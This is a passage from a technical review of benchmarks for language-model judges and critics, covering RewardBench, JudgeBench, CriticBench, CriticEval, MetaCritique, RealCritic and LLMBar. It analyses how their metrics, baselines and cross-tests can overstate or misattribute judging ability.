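| DeepSeek-GRM, 27 billion | Trained | 79.2% | 56.5% |

These papers do not all count correct verdicts the same way. Untrained Llama-3.3-70B scored 48.6% on JudgeBench in the J1 paper, which required the right verdict in both orders of the two responses, but 63.1% in *JudgePanel* (2026), the source of the DeepSeek-GRM figures. That difference is larger than J1's entire gain on JudgeBench from training. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 14-point lead over the best trained judge in the table is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

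The scores for the prompted models also leave out ties, which helps a judge that declares a tie whenever it is unsure. *Reliability without Validity* also reports Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement with the labels and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If both labels are equally common, 96.4% agreement gives a kappa of 0.93. The published value for Gemini 3.1 Pro is 0.84, probably because ties count against it. Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest kappa, at 0.88.

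Kappa also shows that RewardBench no longer separates strong judges well. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both reach 0.88 on RewardBench, but GPT-5.4 reaches only 0.61 on JudgeBench, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro. A new judge that matches the best models on RewardBench may still be far behind them on harder pairs.

Some of the remaining errors on RewardBench may come from wrong labels rather than from the judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that frontier models from different companies tend to make the same errors. Their average error correlation was 0.42, compared with 0.07 between a frontier model and an open-weight judge. The experiment could not identify the cause, but wrong labels would produce this pattern. Every judge that understood a mislabelled pair would give the correct verdict and be marked wrong, while weaker judges would be less consistent. A judge with 95%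 accuracy disagrees with the labels on only about 150 pairs, so even a few dozen wrong labels would matter. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety preference dataset, the frontier models' advantage in accuracy mostly disappeared.

Papers on trained judges often compare them with older prompted models. In *RIGHTDIFF*, the prompted models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-70B, all from 2024. *JudgePanel* reports that its judge beat every 70-billion-parameter model in its comparison, despite being a fifth of their size. This is useful to anyone who needs a cheap judge, but it is weak evidence of how the judge would compare with frontier models.

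Published comparisons on RewardBench 2 are also out of date. Wizwand's *Reward Modeling on RewardBench 2 (test)*, a page that collects scores from papers, lists CE-RM-4B, a trained judge with apparently only 4 billion parameters, at 76.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 75.9, both dated January 2026. The Letter Two named Gemini 2.5 Flash among the leaders when the benchmark appeared in June 2025. A small trained judge has therefore caught up with a good prompted model from 2025, but these figures don't show how it compares with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

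A generative judge's verdict can still change with the order in which it sees the responses. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that this happened on 21.9% of items for a generative judge, but on only 0.2% for a scalar reward model, which scores each response separately. The effect seems to be larger on harder pairs. In *JudgePanel*, DeepSeek-R1-70B gave the same verdict in both orders on 92% of RewardBench pairs but only 72% of the harder JudgeBench pairs.

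A high score on a verdict test may also come from general ability rather than skill at judging in particular. In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) ranked 15 models by the quality of their responses and again by how well they judged other models' responses. On a set of difficult, mostly technical requests, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. GPT-4o supplied the correct verdicts for both rankings, so a model with similar preferences would do well on each. They also discarded about half the pairs because GPT-4o's verdict changed when the two responses were swapped, and the correlation was much weaker with those pairs included. Still, the result is another reason to compare a trained judge with its own base model before attributing its score to the training.

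### Finding wrong answers: CriticBench

Three benchmarks have used the name CriticBench. Here, *CriticBench* refers to the one that kept the name (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024). Luo and colleagues built another from three reasoning tasks in 2023 but did not release it. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) later renamed theirs *CriticEval*.

CriticBench contains 3,825 responses to questions from 15 datasets in five domains: mathematics, commonsense, symbolic reasoning, code and algorithmic tasks. Eight models from the LLaMA, Vicuna and GPT families wrote the responses. In one algorithmic task, the model has to repeat a phrase four times and, on the odd repetitions, drop every word that starts with a vowel. The critic sees one response at a time and must decide whether it is correct.

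Lin and colleagues checked the responses automatically, then with GPT-4, and settled disagreements by hand. This caught errors that an answer key or a set of tests would miss. In one coding task, a function had to keep only the words whose length is a prime number. The response passed every test, but its final label is "wrong" because it kept only words of 2, 3, 5 or 7 letters and would have dropped an 11-letter word.

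CriticBench measures how well a critic finds wrong responses. Precision $P$ is the share of flagged responses that really are wrong, recall $R$ is the share of wrong responses that the critic flags, and F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Of the responses, 51.63% are wrong. A critic that flips a coin has a precision of 0.5163 and a recall of 0.5, which gives an F1 of 50.80 on a 100-point scale. That is exactly the random baseline in the paper. But a critic that calls every response wrong has the same precision and a recall of 1, so its score is

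$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.5163 \times 1}{0.5163 + 1} = 0.681$$

A critic with no ability at all can therefore score 68.1, about 17 points above the published baseline.

This calculation assumes that the benchmark pools all responses before computing F1. The paper doesn't state this, but its numbers fit pooling, not averaging. The random baselines for the five domains average 48.2, or 49.9 when weighted by the number of responses, not 50.80. GPT-4's domain scores average 82.0, or 83.8 when weighted, while its published overall score is 86.0.

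Of the 15 models without special critique training, only GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 exceeded 68.1, and GPT-3.5 did so only when prompted for a bare verdict, scoring 69.9. Auto-J also fell short, at 65.3. A model can beat the random baseline just by objecting more often, though Lin and colleagues treat a score above it as a sign of some ability to critique.

The next table gives the same comparison by domain. The scores for the GPT models come from prompts that included worked examples.

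| Domain | Responses that are wrong | F1 for always "wrong" | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 66.5% | 79.9 | 62.0 | 92.6 |
| Commonsense | 44.0% | 61.1 | 50.2 | 71.6 |
| Symbolic reasoning | 34.5% | 51.3 | 64.5 | 90.8 |
| Code | 62.9% | 77.2 | 73.1 | 91.4 |
| Algorithmic tasks | 34.0% | 50.8 | 46.2 | 63.5 |

GPT-4 clearly beat the trivial critic in every domain, while GPT-3.5 did so only in symbolic reasoning. GPT-3.5 scored higher on code (73.1) than on symbolic reasoning (64.5) only because more of the programs were wrong.

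A critic can score below 68.1, the F1 of a critic that always objects, and still be useful. Suppose a critic flags 55% of the wrong responses and is right in 80% of its objections. Its F1 is 65.2, but it classifies about 70% of all responses correctly, compared with 51.6% for the critic that always objects. F1 ranks the less accurate critic higher because it doesn't count the correct responses that a critic recognises as correct. Averaging the accuracy on right and wrong responses would fix this, since a critic that always objects would then score 50%.

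The prompt can also change how often a model flags responses. Vicuna-13B flagged 22% of responses when prompted for only a verdict, but 4.8% of the same responses when prompted for an analysis too, and its F1 fell from 41.0 to 11.8. A trained judge may therefore score higher than its base model simply because it flags more responses.

Lin and colleagues also had the models revise the responses, 48.4% of which were correct before revision. With worked examples in the prompt, the models' average accuracy after revision fell slightly to 46.5%, though GPT-4 reached 70.0%. When the models revised only the responses known to be wrong, the average was 55.1%. Part of that improvement was guaranteed, because the models could no longer change correct answers to wrong ones.

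A correct verdict says little about the critique behind it. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RealCritic*, had people rate critiques written for CriticBench, with these results:

| | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality critique | 55.3% | 14.6% |
| Low-quality critique | 26.0% | 4.1% |

In this sample, a correct verdict was no sign of a better critique. People rated 68% of the critiques with a correct verdict as high quality, compared with 78% of those with a wrong one. The difference may be due to chance or to generous grading.

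### Comparing the critique with a reference

If a verdict can't show how good the critique is, the critique must be graded directly. GPT-4 graded the critiques in the tests of Shepherd and Auto-J, where it may have rewarded clear structure over accuracy. Lan and colleagues addressed this problem in *CriticEval* by giving GPT-4 a good critique for comparison.

CriticEval covers nine tasks: translation, summarisation, question answering, general chat, harmlessness, two forms of mathematical reasoning, and coding with or without the results of running the program. For each task, it tests up to four abilities:

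- Feedback: the model critiques and scores one response.
- Comparison: it explains which of two responses is better.
- Correction: it revises a response.
- Meta-feedback: it scores a critique written by another model.

The tests use responses that range from poor to good, because errors in good responses are harder to see. Human annotators called 75% of the errors in low-quality responses obvious and 9% subtle, compared with 20% and 48% in high-quality responses. Models' critiques were accordingly weaker on high-quality responses, averaging 4.66 out of 10, than on low-quality ones, where they averaged 5.14. Their critiques were also much weaker in mathematics and coding, averaging 3.2, than in the other five tasks, where they averaged 4.9. Missing an error was one of the models' most common failures.

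GPT-4 drafted each reference critique, and people then checked and edited the draft. For mathematics and coding, GPT-4 was given the correct answer. To grade a new critique, GPT-4 compares it with the reference, which is assumed to deserve an 8, and scores it from 1 to 10. Fixing the reference score at 8 helps make scores comparable across tasks such as translation and coding. Lan and colleagues also found no sign that GPT-4 favoured longer critiques when it had these references.

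One test of the grading compared GPT-4's scores for critiques with human scores. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement in ranking, the correlation was 47 when GPT-4 graded without good reference critiques to compare with and 66 when it had them, while people averaged 79. The references closed about 60% of the gap between GPT-4 and people. They barely helped GPT-3.5, which rose from 16 to 17, so a weak grader remains weak even with references.

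On the main test, GPT-4 averaged 7.8 across feedback, comparison and correction, just below the references. Among the open models, InternLM2-20B averaged 6.2 and Qwen-72B 6.0. Auto-J's feedback scored 4.2, compared with 3.7 for LLaMA-2-13B. GPT-4's lead is partly suspect because GPT-4 also drafted the references and did the grading, which gave critiques in its own style an advantage. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns of a similar circularity when one family of judges supplies both the training reward and the final grades, and recommends using an unrelated judge, human grades or checkable answers for the final test.

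CriticEval's correction test shows how much good feedback can help. In mathematics and coding, revisions were correct 14.4% of the time without feedback, 13.0% with the model's own feedback and 43.7% with human-edited feedback. The models' own feedback therefore didn't help on these tasks. The last figure may overstate the benefit of good feedback, because GPT-4 had the correct answer when it drafted the feedback and may have revealed part of it.

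### Scoring a critique fact by fact

*The Critique of Critique* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced MetaCritique, which measures a critique's false claims and missing claims separately. A single score out of 10 doesn't show whether a critique lost marks for one or the other. GPT-4 first writes its own answer to the question and a reference critique. It then splits the reference critique and the tested critique into small factual claims and checks each one. Precision is the share of the tested critique's claims that are true. Recall is the share of the reference claims that the tested critique states or implies. F1 combines them with the same formula as in CriticBench.

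The wrong response in the battery example, which treated resistors of 4 and 6 ohms in series as if they were in parallel and gave a current of 5 amperes, can serve as an illustration. Suppose the reference critique contains five claims:

1. The answer of 5 amperes is wrong.
2. The resistors are in series.
3. The response used the formula for parallel resistors.
4. The total resistance is 10 ohms.
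5. The current is 1.2 amperes.

Suppose a critic writes, "The answer of 5 amperes is wrong. The response is right to divide voltage by resistance, but it makes an arithmetic mistake in the division." The first two of these three claims are true, so precision is 2/3. Only the first appears in the reference, so recall is 1/5, and F1 is 0.31. The shorter critique "The answer of 5 amperes is wrong" has a precision of 1 and the same recall, which gives an F1 of 0.33, so the penalty for sending the reader to the wrong step is small.

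Another critic might write, "The resistors are in series, so the total resistance is 10 ohms." Both claims are true, and they cover two of the five reference claims, which gives an F1 of 0.57. If the checker decides that the critique also implies that 5 amperes is wrong, recall rises to 3/5 and F1 to 0.75. The critique gives a reader enough to correct the answer by dividing 12 by 10, but it still loses marks because the method weights all five claims equally.

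Sun and colleagues tested MetaCritique on 100 answers with 300 critiques. GPT-4's checks of individual claims were right 85–89% of the time, about as often as a human checker's. For critiques written by models, MetaCritique's F1 had a correlation of 0.89 with the human score, while a single overall grade from GPT-4 had a correlation of only 0.39. But the human score used the same formula, claims and GPT-4 references, and people replaced GPT-4 only in deciding whether each claim was true or covered. The high correlation therefore confirms that GPT-4 can do the checking, but not that the references were complete or that F1 measures what readers value.

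The critiques people wrote for Shepherd had the highest precision, 83%, but their average F1 was 64, below GPT-3.5's 69 and Auto-J's 71. On the 100 test answers, the human critiques contained 3.3 claims on average, compared with 7.0 in GPT-4's references. A person who names the one decisive error and stops will lose recall for every smaller point in GPT-4's reference. Sun and colleagues also advise against measuring recall on creative tasks, where good critics may make quite different suggestions.

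### Testing what a critique achieves

Tang and colleagues avoid grading the text altogether. In *RealCritic*, a model reads a question and a solution, writes a critique, and then writes a corrected solution. Its score is the share of corrected solutions that are right:

$$\text{score} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathbb{1}(y' \text{ is correct})\big], \qquad (c, y') \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, y)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ the original solution, $c$ the critique and $y'$ the correction. RealCritic calls this a closed-loop test because the critique feeds back into the solution. Training methods such as CTRL base a reward on the same idea, but they use a separate actor to write the correction, while RealCritic has one model write both the critique and the correction.

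The benchmark has 2,093 solutions to questions from eight datasets. Five datasets cover mathematics, from school to olympiad level, and three contain multiple-choice questions, mostly in science. About half the solutions are correct. The team took correct solutions from the weakest model that had solved a question, because such solutions often contain doubtful steps and are harder to judge. It took wrong solutions from the strongest model that had failed, because their fuller reasoning gives a critic more to examine.

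Models are tested in three settings. In self-critique, a model corrects its own solution. In cross-critique, it corrects the solutions in the collection, which come from other models. In iterative critique, it repeats the process over several rounds. The table gives average scores for single rounds.

| Model | Solving directly | Self-critique | Cross-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 56.0% | 51.7% | 55.8% |
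| Mistral-Large | 58.9% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6% | 62.5% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0% | 61.0% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 54.1% | 55.1% |
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 62.6% | 65.6% |

Only o1-mini, the one reasoning model, improved by criticising its own work. The gain depends on two datasets where its direct answers look suspiciously poor, though Tang and colleagues treat it as a major difference between reasoning models and ordinary ones. On ARC, a set of school science questions, o1-mini solved 68% and the other models solved 87–94%. On College Math, it solved 20% and the others solved at least 40%. After self-critique, its scores were close to theirs. The first attempts may have had a problem with format or length that a second attempt fixed. On the other six datasets, self-critique lowered o1-mini's average by 2.9 points.

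In the iterative setting, o1-mini kept its gains over several rounds and Qwen2.5-72B stayed about level. Critiques from LLaMA, Mistral and the mathematical Qwen model became less effective with each round.

For cross-critique, Tang and colleagues use a baseline of 50%, the score a critic would get by approving every solution. Every model's average exceeds it. However, a model might ignore the supplied solution and solve the problem afresh, and its correction would earn full credit whether or not the critique had helped. They reduced this risk with a carefully worded prompt and a check on the output. The check can catch a model that openly starts again, but probably not one that works out the answer first and then writes a critique to fit it.

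The direct-solving scores are a baseline for cross-critique, since a model could ignore the solution it is given and start again. Four of the six models scored lower in cross-critique than in direct solving, so on average the other model's solution did not help them. A stricter baseline is the better score, on each dataset, from either approving every solution or ignoring it and starting again. GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1-70B did not beat this baseline on any of the eight datasets. The mathematical Qwen model beat it on three and o1-mini on five, though o1-mini's weak direct-solving scores made its baseline easier to beat.

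A high RealCritic score can thus come from good critiquing, good problem solving or both. To separate them, the solution should be revised by a model other than the critic that can't solve most of the problems alone. The critic must also not give away the answer. JETTS, another benchmark described in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, includes a test of critiques used for revision. It also has two tasks that need only verdicts, in which judges rank finished responses or choose which partial responses to continue. In these two tasks, a judge that has worked out the answer can use it to choose well but cannot submit it.

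## Did judges trained by imitation work outside their training tasks?

Developers of the early judges mostly tested them on data that resembled the training data. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested PandaLM, Auto-J, Prometheus and JudgeLM on one another's tests and concluded that a trained judge is not a general substitute for GPT-4. JudgeLM scores two responses and then explains the scores. Its developers trained it from Vicuna, an open chat model, on judgments written by GPT-4.

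### Four judges on one another's tests

The first three tests in the table are pairwise. The last column gives the correlation between a judge's ratings of single responses and GPT-4's. An asterisk marks a judge's own test.

| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM, 7 billion | 82.4%* | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM, 7 billion | 66.4% | 69.0%* | 40.0% | 0.42 |
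| Auto-J, 13 billion | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6%* | 0.61 |
| Prometheus, 13 billion | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% | 0.86* |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% | 64.4% | 42.7% | 0.64 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.74 |

PandaLM's 69.0% on its own test is ten points higher than its developers reported, possibly because the two teams treated contradictory verdicts differently.

Prometheus had the worst results. It was trained to rate one response from 1 to 5, but the pairwise prompt asked for two ratings in one output. When the researchers had it grade each response separately and compared the two ratings, its score rose from 24.6% to 54.2% on JudgeLM's test, from 29.0% to 45.3% on PandaLM's, and from 16.2% to 47.8% on Auto-J's. On Auto-J's test, it then scored higher than JudgeLM and PandaLM, which were both trained on comparisons. That test suits separate grading, because the order of the responses cannot affect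 the ratings and equal ratings count as a tie, which is the right verdict for 27% of the pairs. Even so, Prometheus could tell better responses from worse ones, and much of its failure came from the unfamiliar format.

JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained only to compare responses, and their ratings of single responses matched GPT-4's much less closely than Prometheus's did. Prometheus also matched the reference scores more closely than GPT-4 itself did, but those scores came from an earlier version of GPT-4, whose scoring Prometheus had been trained to imitate.

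Huang and colleagues conclude that judges overfit to their training format and lose their generality, but their results support the first claim better than the second. On PandaLM's test of 999 pairs, Auto-J scored 72.2%, higher than PandaLM itself, and JudgeLM came within eight pairs of PandaLM. Both had learned from different questions and responses than PandaLM had, so their skill carried over to new data in the same format.

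Auto-J is larger than PandaLM and started from a newer model, which may explain its lead. JudgeLM can be compared more fairly, because its researchers also trained its base model, Vicuna-7B, on each of the other judges' training sets. The version trained on PandaLM's data scored 72.4% on PandaLM's test, against JudgeLM's 68.2%, and the version trained on Auto-J's data scored 47.6% on Auto-J's test, against JudgeLM's 45.3%. Training on another team's comparisons therefore lowered the score by only two to four points. On Prometheus's test, where the format also changed, the version trained on Prometheus's data had a correlation of 0.83, while JudgeLM's was only 0.40.

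The comparison isn't perfect, since JudgeLM had far more training data than Auto-J's 3,436 pairs. It also has no score for untrained Vicuna on these tests, so it can't show how much JudgeLM gained from training. But it suggests that a new format hurt performance far more than new questions did.

The team also tested the four judges on MT-Bench pairs in which a user asks a question and then a follow-up. The judges had trained only on single questions. They agreed with the human verdict on 49–55% of the pairs, compared with 67% for GPT-4. PandaLM did best of the four, although it had trailed JudgeLM and Auto-J on most of the other pairwise tests. The team again reported no scores for the untrained models, which may have done just as poorly on these longer conversations.

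### Responses that only look better

LLMBar, a benchmark by Zeng and colleagues (2023), tests whether a judge can pick the response that follows the instruction, even when the other is more polished. For example, if a user asks for a one-sentence summary of a news story, a plain but accurate sentence is better than a fluent, detailed paragraph. LLMBar has 100 ordinary pairs of responses and 319 adversarial pairs, in which the worse response looks better.

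The adversarial pairs come in four sets. In Neighbor, the worse response answers a similar request from a dataset, and in GPTInst it answers a similar request written by GPT-4. In GPTOut, GPT-4 wrote a flawed response directly, and in Manual, people constructed the pairs.

| Judge | Ordinary pairs | Neighbor | GPTInst | GPTOut | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | 62.0% | 23.1% | 26.1% | 46.8% | 28.3% |
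| PandaLM | 59.0% | 16.5% | 21.7% | 42.6% | 26.1% |
| Auto-J | 70.0% | 20.9% | 21.7% | 46.8% | 23.9% |
| Prometheus, 7 billion | 53.0% | 22.4% | 17.4% | 27.7% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4 | 93.5% | 64.2% | 76.6% | 76.6% | 75.0% |

Most of the judges' adversarial scores are between 17% and 33%, well below the 50% expected from guessing between two responses. The exceptions are three scores of 43–47% on GPTOut, which has only 47 pairs, so guessing could easily have produced them. Scores far below 50% suggest a systematic error, which Huang and colleagues attribute to a preference for fluent, formal or wordy responses. They add that this preference may also have raised the judges' scores on their own tests, where the more polished response is often the better one.

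Ties may account for part of the shortfall. Auto-J and PandaLM can output a tie, and the other two judges can give equal scores. LLMBar has no tied pairs, so a tie presumably counted as an error. A judge choosing at random among three verdicts would be right 33% of the time, and most of the scores are below that too, but by a much smaller margin. Prometheus also had to use the two-rating prompt that had already failed on the other pairwise tests.

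The results don't show whether judge training caused the bias, because the researchers did not test Vicuna or the LLaMA models before training, and those models may already have preferred polished text. The researchers also trained a small classifier based on DeBERTa, a model that reads text but does not generate it. The classifier scored 27–55% on the adversarial sets, higher than the judges on every set. The researchers suggest that learning to write fluent text may also teach a model to prefer it. If so, the bias began before judge training, which did not remove it.

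### New criteria and new prompts

A user may care about only one quality, such as factual accuracy, so Huang and colleagues also tested the judges on single qualities. They used HaluEval for detecting made-up facts in responses, ToxicChat for detecting toxic messages, and SALAD-Bench for choosing the safer of two responses. They ran Auto-J with its usual prompt and then with one that named the quality.

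| Test | Auto-J, usual prompt | Auto-J, specific prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, question answering | 59.6% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| HaluEval, summaries | 53.5% | 53.1% | 62.6% | 72.0% |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 64.5% | 63.1% | 72.1% | 84.5% |
| ToxicChat | 87.7% | 87.4% | 95.1% | 94.5% |
| SALAD-Bench | 71.8% | 86.9% | 95.5% | 98.8% |

Accuracy overstates the judges' performance on ToxicChat because most of its messages are harmless. On F1, which gives the rare toxic messages more weight, Auto-J scored 52 and GPT-4 scored 83.

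The researchers report that the specific prompts made almost no difference and conclude that the judges had lost the ability to understand instructions. That fits the first four rows, but on SALAD-Bench the specific prompt raised Auto-J's score by 15 points, so Auto-J could evidently apply a new criterion in some conditions. The prompts may explain the difference. For HaluEval and ToxicChat, the researchers added only short phrases such as "about factuality". For SALAD-Bench, they told Auto-J to focus on safety and defined an unsafe response as one with insults, threats or obscene words. SALAD-Bench is also pairwise, the format of most of Auto-J's training.

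The results for Prometheus are more surprising, because it was trained on thousands of scoring rubrics. On its own test, it did as well with new rubrics (0.87) as with familiar ones (0.86). But on HaluEval it scored only 45–51% with a rubric for factuality. GPT-4 had written the rubrics, responses and scores in Prometheus's own test, so even the new rubrics resembled the old ones. HaluEval tests whether a judge can detect false statements, and a clear rubric is little help if the model lacks the relevant information.

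The team also tried two common ways of improving a prompt, the first of which was to ask for an explanation before the verdict. GPT-3.5 improved from 64.4% to 70.0% on PandaLM's test, but JudgeLM and PandaLM kept giving their verdicts first. This is the paper's clearest evidence that the judges had stopped following instructions.

The second technique was to add two to four worked examples. JudgeLM dropped from 68.2% to 41.1% on PandaLM's test and Auto-J from 72.2% to 68.4%, while PandaLM stayed at 69.0%. In Huang and colleagues' own results, examples also lowered GPT-4's score from 75.8% to 64.9% and GPT-3.5's score on JudgeLM's test, although they write that both techniques greatly improved the proprietary models. A lower score with examples therefore does not necessarily mean that a judge has lost a general ability.

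### Is a trained judge only a classifier?

The researchers attribute all these failures to training, which they say turns a judge into a "task-specific classifier". A classifier picks from a fixed set of labels and cannot respond to a new instruction. To test this, they trained three models on each judge's data. The first was Vicuna, trained to write its judgment as text. The second was Vicuna with a new output layer that gives only a verdict or a score. The third was a DeBERTa classifier one-twentieth the size of Vicuna. The table gives each model's result on the test that matches its training data.

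| Test | Vicuna writing text | Vicuna as a classifier | DeBERTa classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM's | 82.4% | 82.2% | 81.3% |
| PandaLM's | 72.4% | 70.9% | 72.3% |
| Auto-J's | 47.6% | 46.8% | 31.7% |
| Prometheus's | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The three models did about equally well except on Auto-J's test, where many items probably exceeded DeBERTa's 512-token limit. This agrees with Auto-J's own ablation, in which a model that gave only verdicts matched the full judge. So a generative model has little advantage when the test resembles the training data.

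The three models also tended to make the same mistakes. On JudgeLM's test, their verdicts agreed more with each other's (F1 of 83–85) than with GPT-4's (64–65). GPT-4 was about as accurate as they were, so the trained models must have shared errors that GPT-4 did not make. Those errors probably came from the training data, because the models differed in size and design.

But these comparisons only show performance on familiar data. Showing that a generative judge transfers no better than a classifier would require testing both on unfamiliar data. The only such case reported is DeBERTa on LLMBar, where the classifier did better. On PandaLM's test, Auto-J did as well as models trained on PandaLM's own data, which a judge that had only memorised its own task could not have done.

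Huang and colleagues also found a practical use for such judges. Their method, CascadedEval, lets the judge decide first and sends GPT-4 the half of the items on which the judge is least certain. They measure uncertainty by the average entropy of the words in the judgment:

$$H_\theta = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} p_\theta(v \mid x, j_{<t}) \log p_\theta(v \mid x, j_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the item, $j_{<t}$ is the judgment so far, $T$ is its length, and $v$ runs over every possible next word. If the judge assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two possible verdicts, the entropy at that word is 0.33. With 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.67. The researchers then subtract the entropy of the untrained model, so the result reflects the confidence that came from judge training.

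On PandaLM's test, JudgeLM judged 79.8% of items correctly in the half where it was more confident, compared with 67.5% in a random half. When GPT-4 judged the less confident half instead, the average over four tests rose from JudgeLM's 69.7% to 77.5%, close to GPT-4's 78.9%. So a judge's reliability varies within a single unfamiliar test, and its probabilities partly indicate which of its judgments are reliable.

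### From general requests to reasoning

Two outside benchmarks include a score for the model before judge training, which the cross-tests lack. On the first, CriticBench, Lin and colleagues tested Auto-J and UltraCM, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model trained on GPT-4's critiques. Both had been trained mainly on general requests rather than reasoning problems. Auto-J had an F1 of 65.3 and UltraCM 61.1.

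The measured gain from judge training depends on how the untrained model is prompted. LLaMA-2-13B-Chat scored 42.9 when it had to analyse the answer before deciding, 47.8 with worked examples, and 58.4 when it gave only a verdict. Auto-J's gain is therefore 22 points over the analysis-first score but seven over the verdict-only score, and UltraCM's gain could be as small as three. Lin and colleagues write that critique training took 13-billion-parameter models past GPT-3.5, but GPT-3.5 outscored both critics when GPT-3.5 gave only a verdict.

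Even the smaller gains may not reflect better judgment. Both critics scored below the 68.1 of a critic that always objects. More generally, suppose a critic flags a share $s$ of the answers at random. Its precision is then 0.516, the share of answers that are wrong, and its recall is $s$, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.516 \times s}{0.516 + s}$$

A critic that flags answers at random would match the untrained model's 58.4 by flagging 67% of them, UltraCM's 61.1 by flagging 75%, and Auto-J's 65.3 by flagging 89%. So training could have produced the whole improvement just by making the models flag more answers. This is plausible for Auto-J, whose training critiques listed only shortcomings. The paper also doesn't explain how the researchers turned Auto-J's output, normally a critique and a rating from 1 to 10, into a verdict of right or wrong. A different cutoff could have changed the score considerably.

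### Where critiques improved

CriticEval is more detailed because it grades the critiques themselves. The table shows GPT-4's average grades, out of 10, for critiques of single responses.

| Task | LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | Auto-J | UltraCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| General chat | 4.3 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Question answering | 5.4 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| Summarisation | 4.4 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
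| Harmlessness | 6.5 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Mathematics, written reasoning | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Mathematics, solved with code | 2.3 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Coding, with test results | 2.1 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Coding, without test results | 1.7 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

Auto-J's low scores on mathematics and coding don't show that training failed to help there, because the untrained model was also weakest at those tasks. Auto-J's critiques are about twice as good on chat as on coding. Familiarity may explain some of that gap, since half of the chat questions come from Chatbot Arena, Auto-J's main source of training pairs.

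However, training raised Auto-J's average score only on the four mathematics and coding tasks, where its critiques are still worst. It averages 3.2 on those tasks, compared with 2.1 for the untrained model. On the other five tasks, both average 5.0, because Auto-J's gains on chat and summarisation cancel its losses on translation and harmlessness. The mathematics and coding tasks therefore account for its entire overall gain, from 3.7 to 4.2.

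The pattern also appears in CriticEval's separate development set. Auto-J again lost about a point on translation and more than a point on harmlessness, and gained 1.2 points on average in mathematics and coding, but its gain on chat shrank from 1.5 points to 0.3. Auto-J may have done worse on translation because it was trained on English judgments, while the translations that Lan and colleagues publish as examples are into Chinese. It may have done worse on harmlessness because its training weakened what its base model, LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, had learned from extensive safety training.

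The gains may again come partly from a greater tendency to find fault. CriticEval also groups its results by response quality. On poor responses, Auto-J's critiques averaged 4.9, compared with 3.5 for the untrained model. On correct or near-perfect responses, they averaged 3.1, compared with 3.7, so training did not make Auto-J better at recognising when there was little to criticise. A model that listed several faults in every response would show the same pattern. Auto-J's score on poor responses does suggest that it often named real faults, though, because GPT-4 graded the critiques against checked references.

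Auto-J improved more evenly when it compared two responses. The grades for its written comparisons rose from 3.3 to 4.6, with gains on eight of the nine tasks and almost no change on harmlessness. It chose the right response in both presentation orders 49% of the time, compared with 23% for the untrained model and 41% for GPT-3.5. Random choice would give 25%, so part of the gain must have come from more consistent verdicts. Auto-J had trained on more than three times as many comparisons as single-response critiques, which may explain why its skill at comparing responses carried over better.

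Lan and colleagues use such results to argue that critique datasets work, but the evidence is mixed. They report that models trained on these datasets beat even LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, but Auto-J's average of 4.21 is slightly higher than the larger model's 4.12, and UltraCM's equals it. TigerScore, a critic trained to list errors in generated text, scored 3.31, below the 3.70 of the 13-billion-parameter chat model without critique training.

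The critics' ratings followed a similar pattern. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with people, Auto-J's ratings had a correlation of 36, compared with 31 for the untrained model, 22 for UltraCM and 18 for TigerScore. UltraCM wrote better critiques than the untrained model but gave less accurate ratings. The comparison shows that training on critiques does not guarantee better critiques on other tasks, but it cannot show which dataset is best, because the critics also differ in format and training method.

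### Training on more kinds of judging

One remedy for a judge that fails because it was trained on only one format is to train it on several. In *Prometheus 2* (2024), Kim, Suk and colleagues trained one copy of a model to score single responses and another to compare pairs, then combined their weights. The combined judge worked in both formats and did better than a model trained on both at once. This fixes the original Prometheus's most visible failure, but because the second format was part of the training, it doesn't show how well a judge handles a format it has never seen.

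Vu, Krishna and colleagues at Google trained FLAMe much more broadly, on over five million human judgments from 102 tasks (*Foundational Autoraters*, 2024). FLAMe models beat the proprietary judges in their comparison on 8 of 12 benchmarks. A version with further training on pairwise preferences reached 87.8% on RewardBench, while GPT-4 reached 85.9% and GPT-4o 84.7%. FLAMe is the strongest evidence from this period against the claim that trained judges cannot replace GPT-4. But broad training makes transfer harder to define, because a new benchmark will often resemble at least one of the 102 training tasks.

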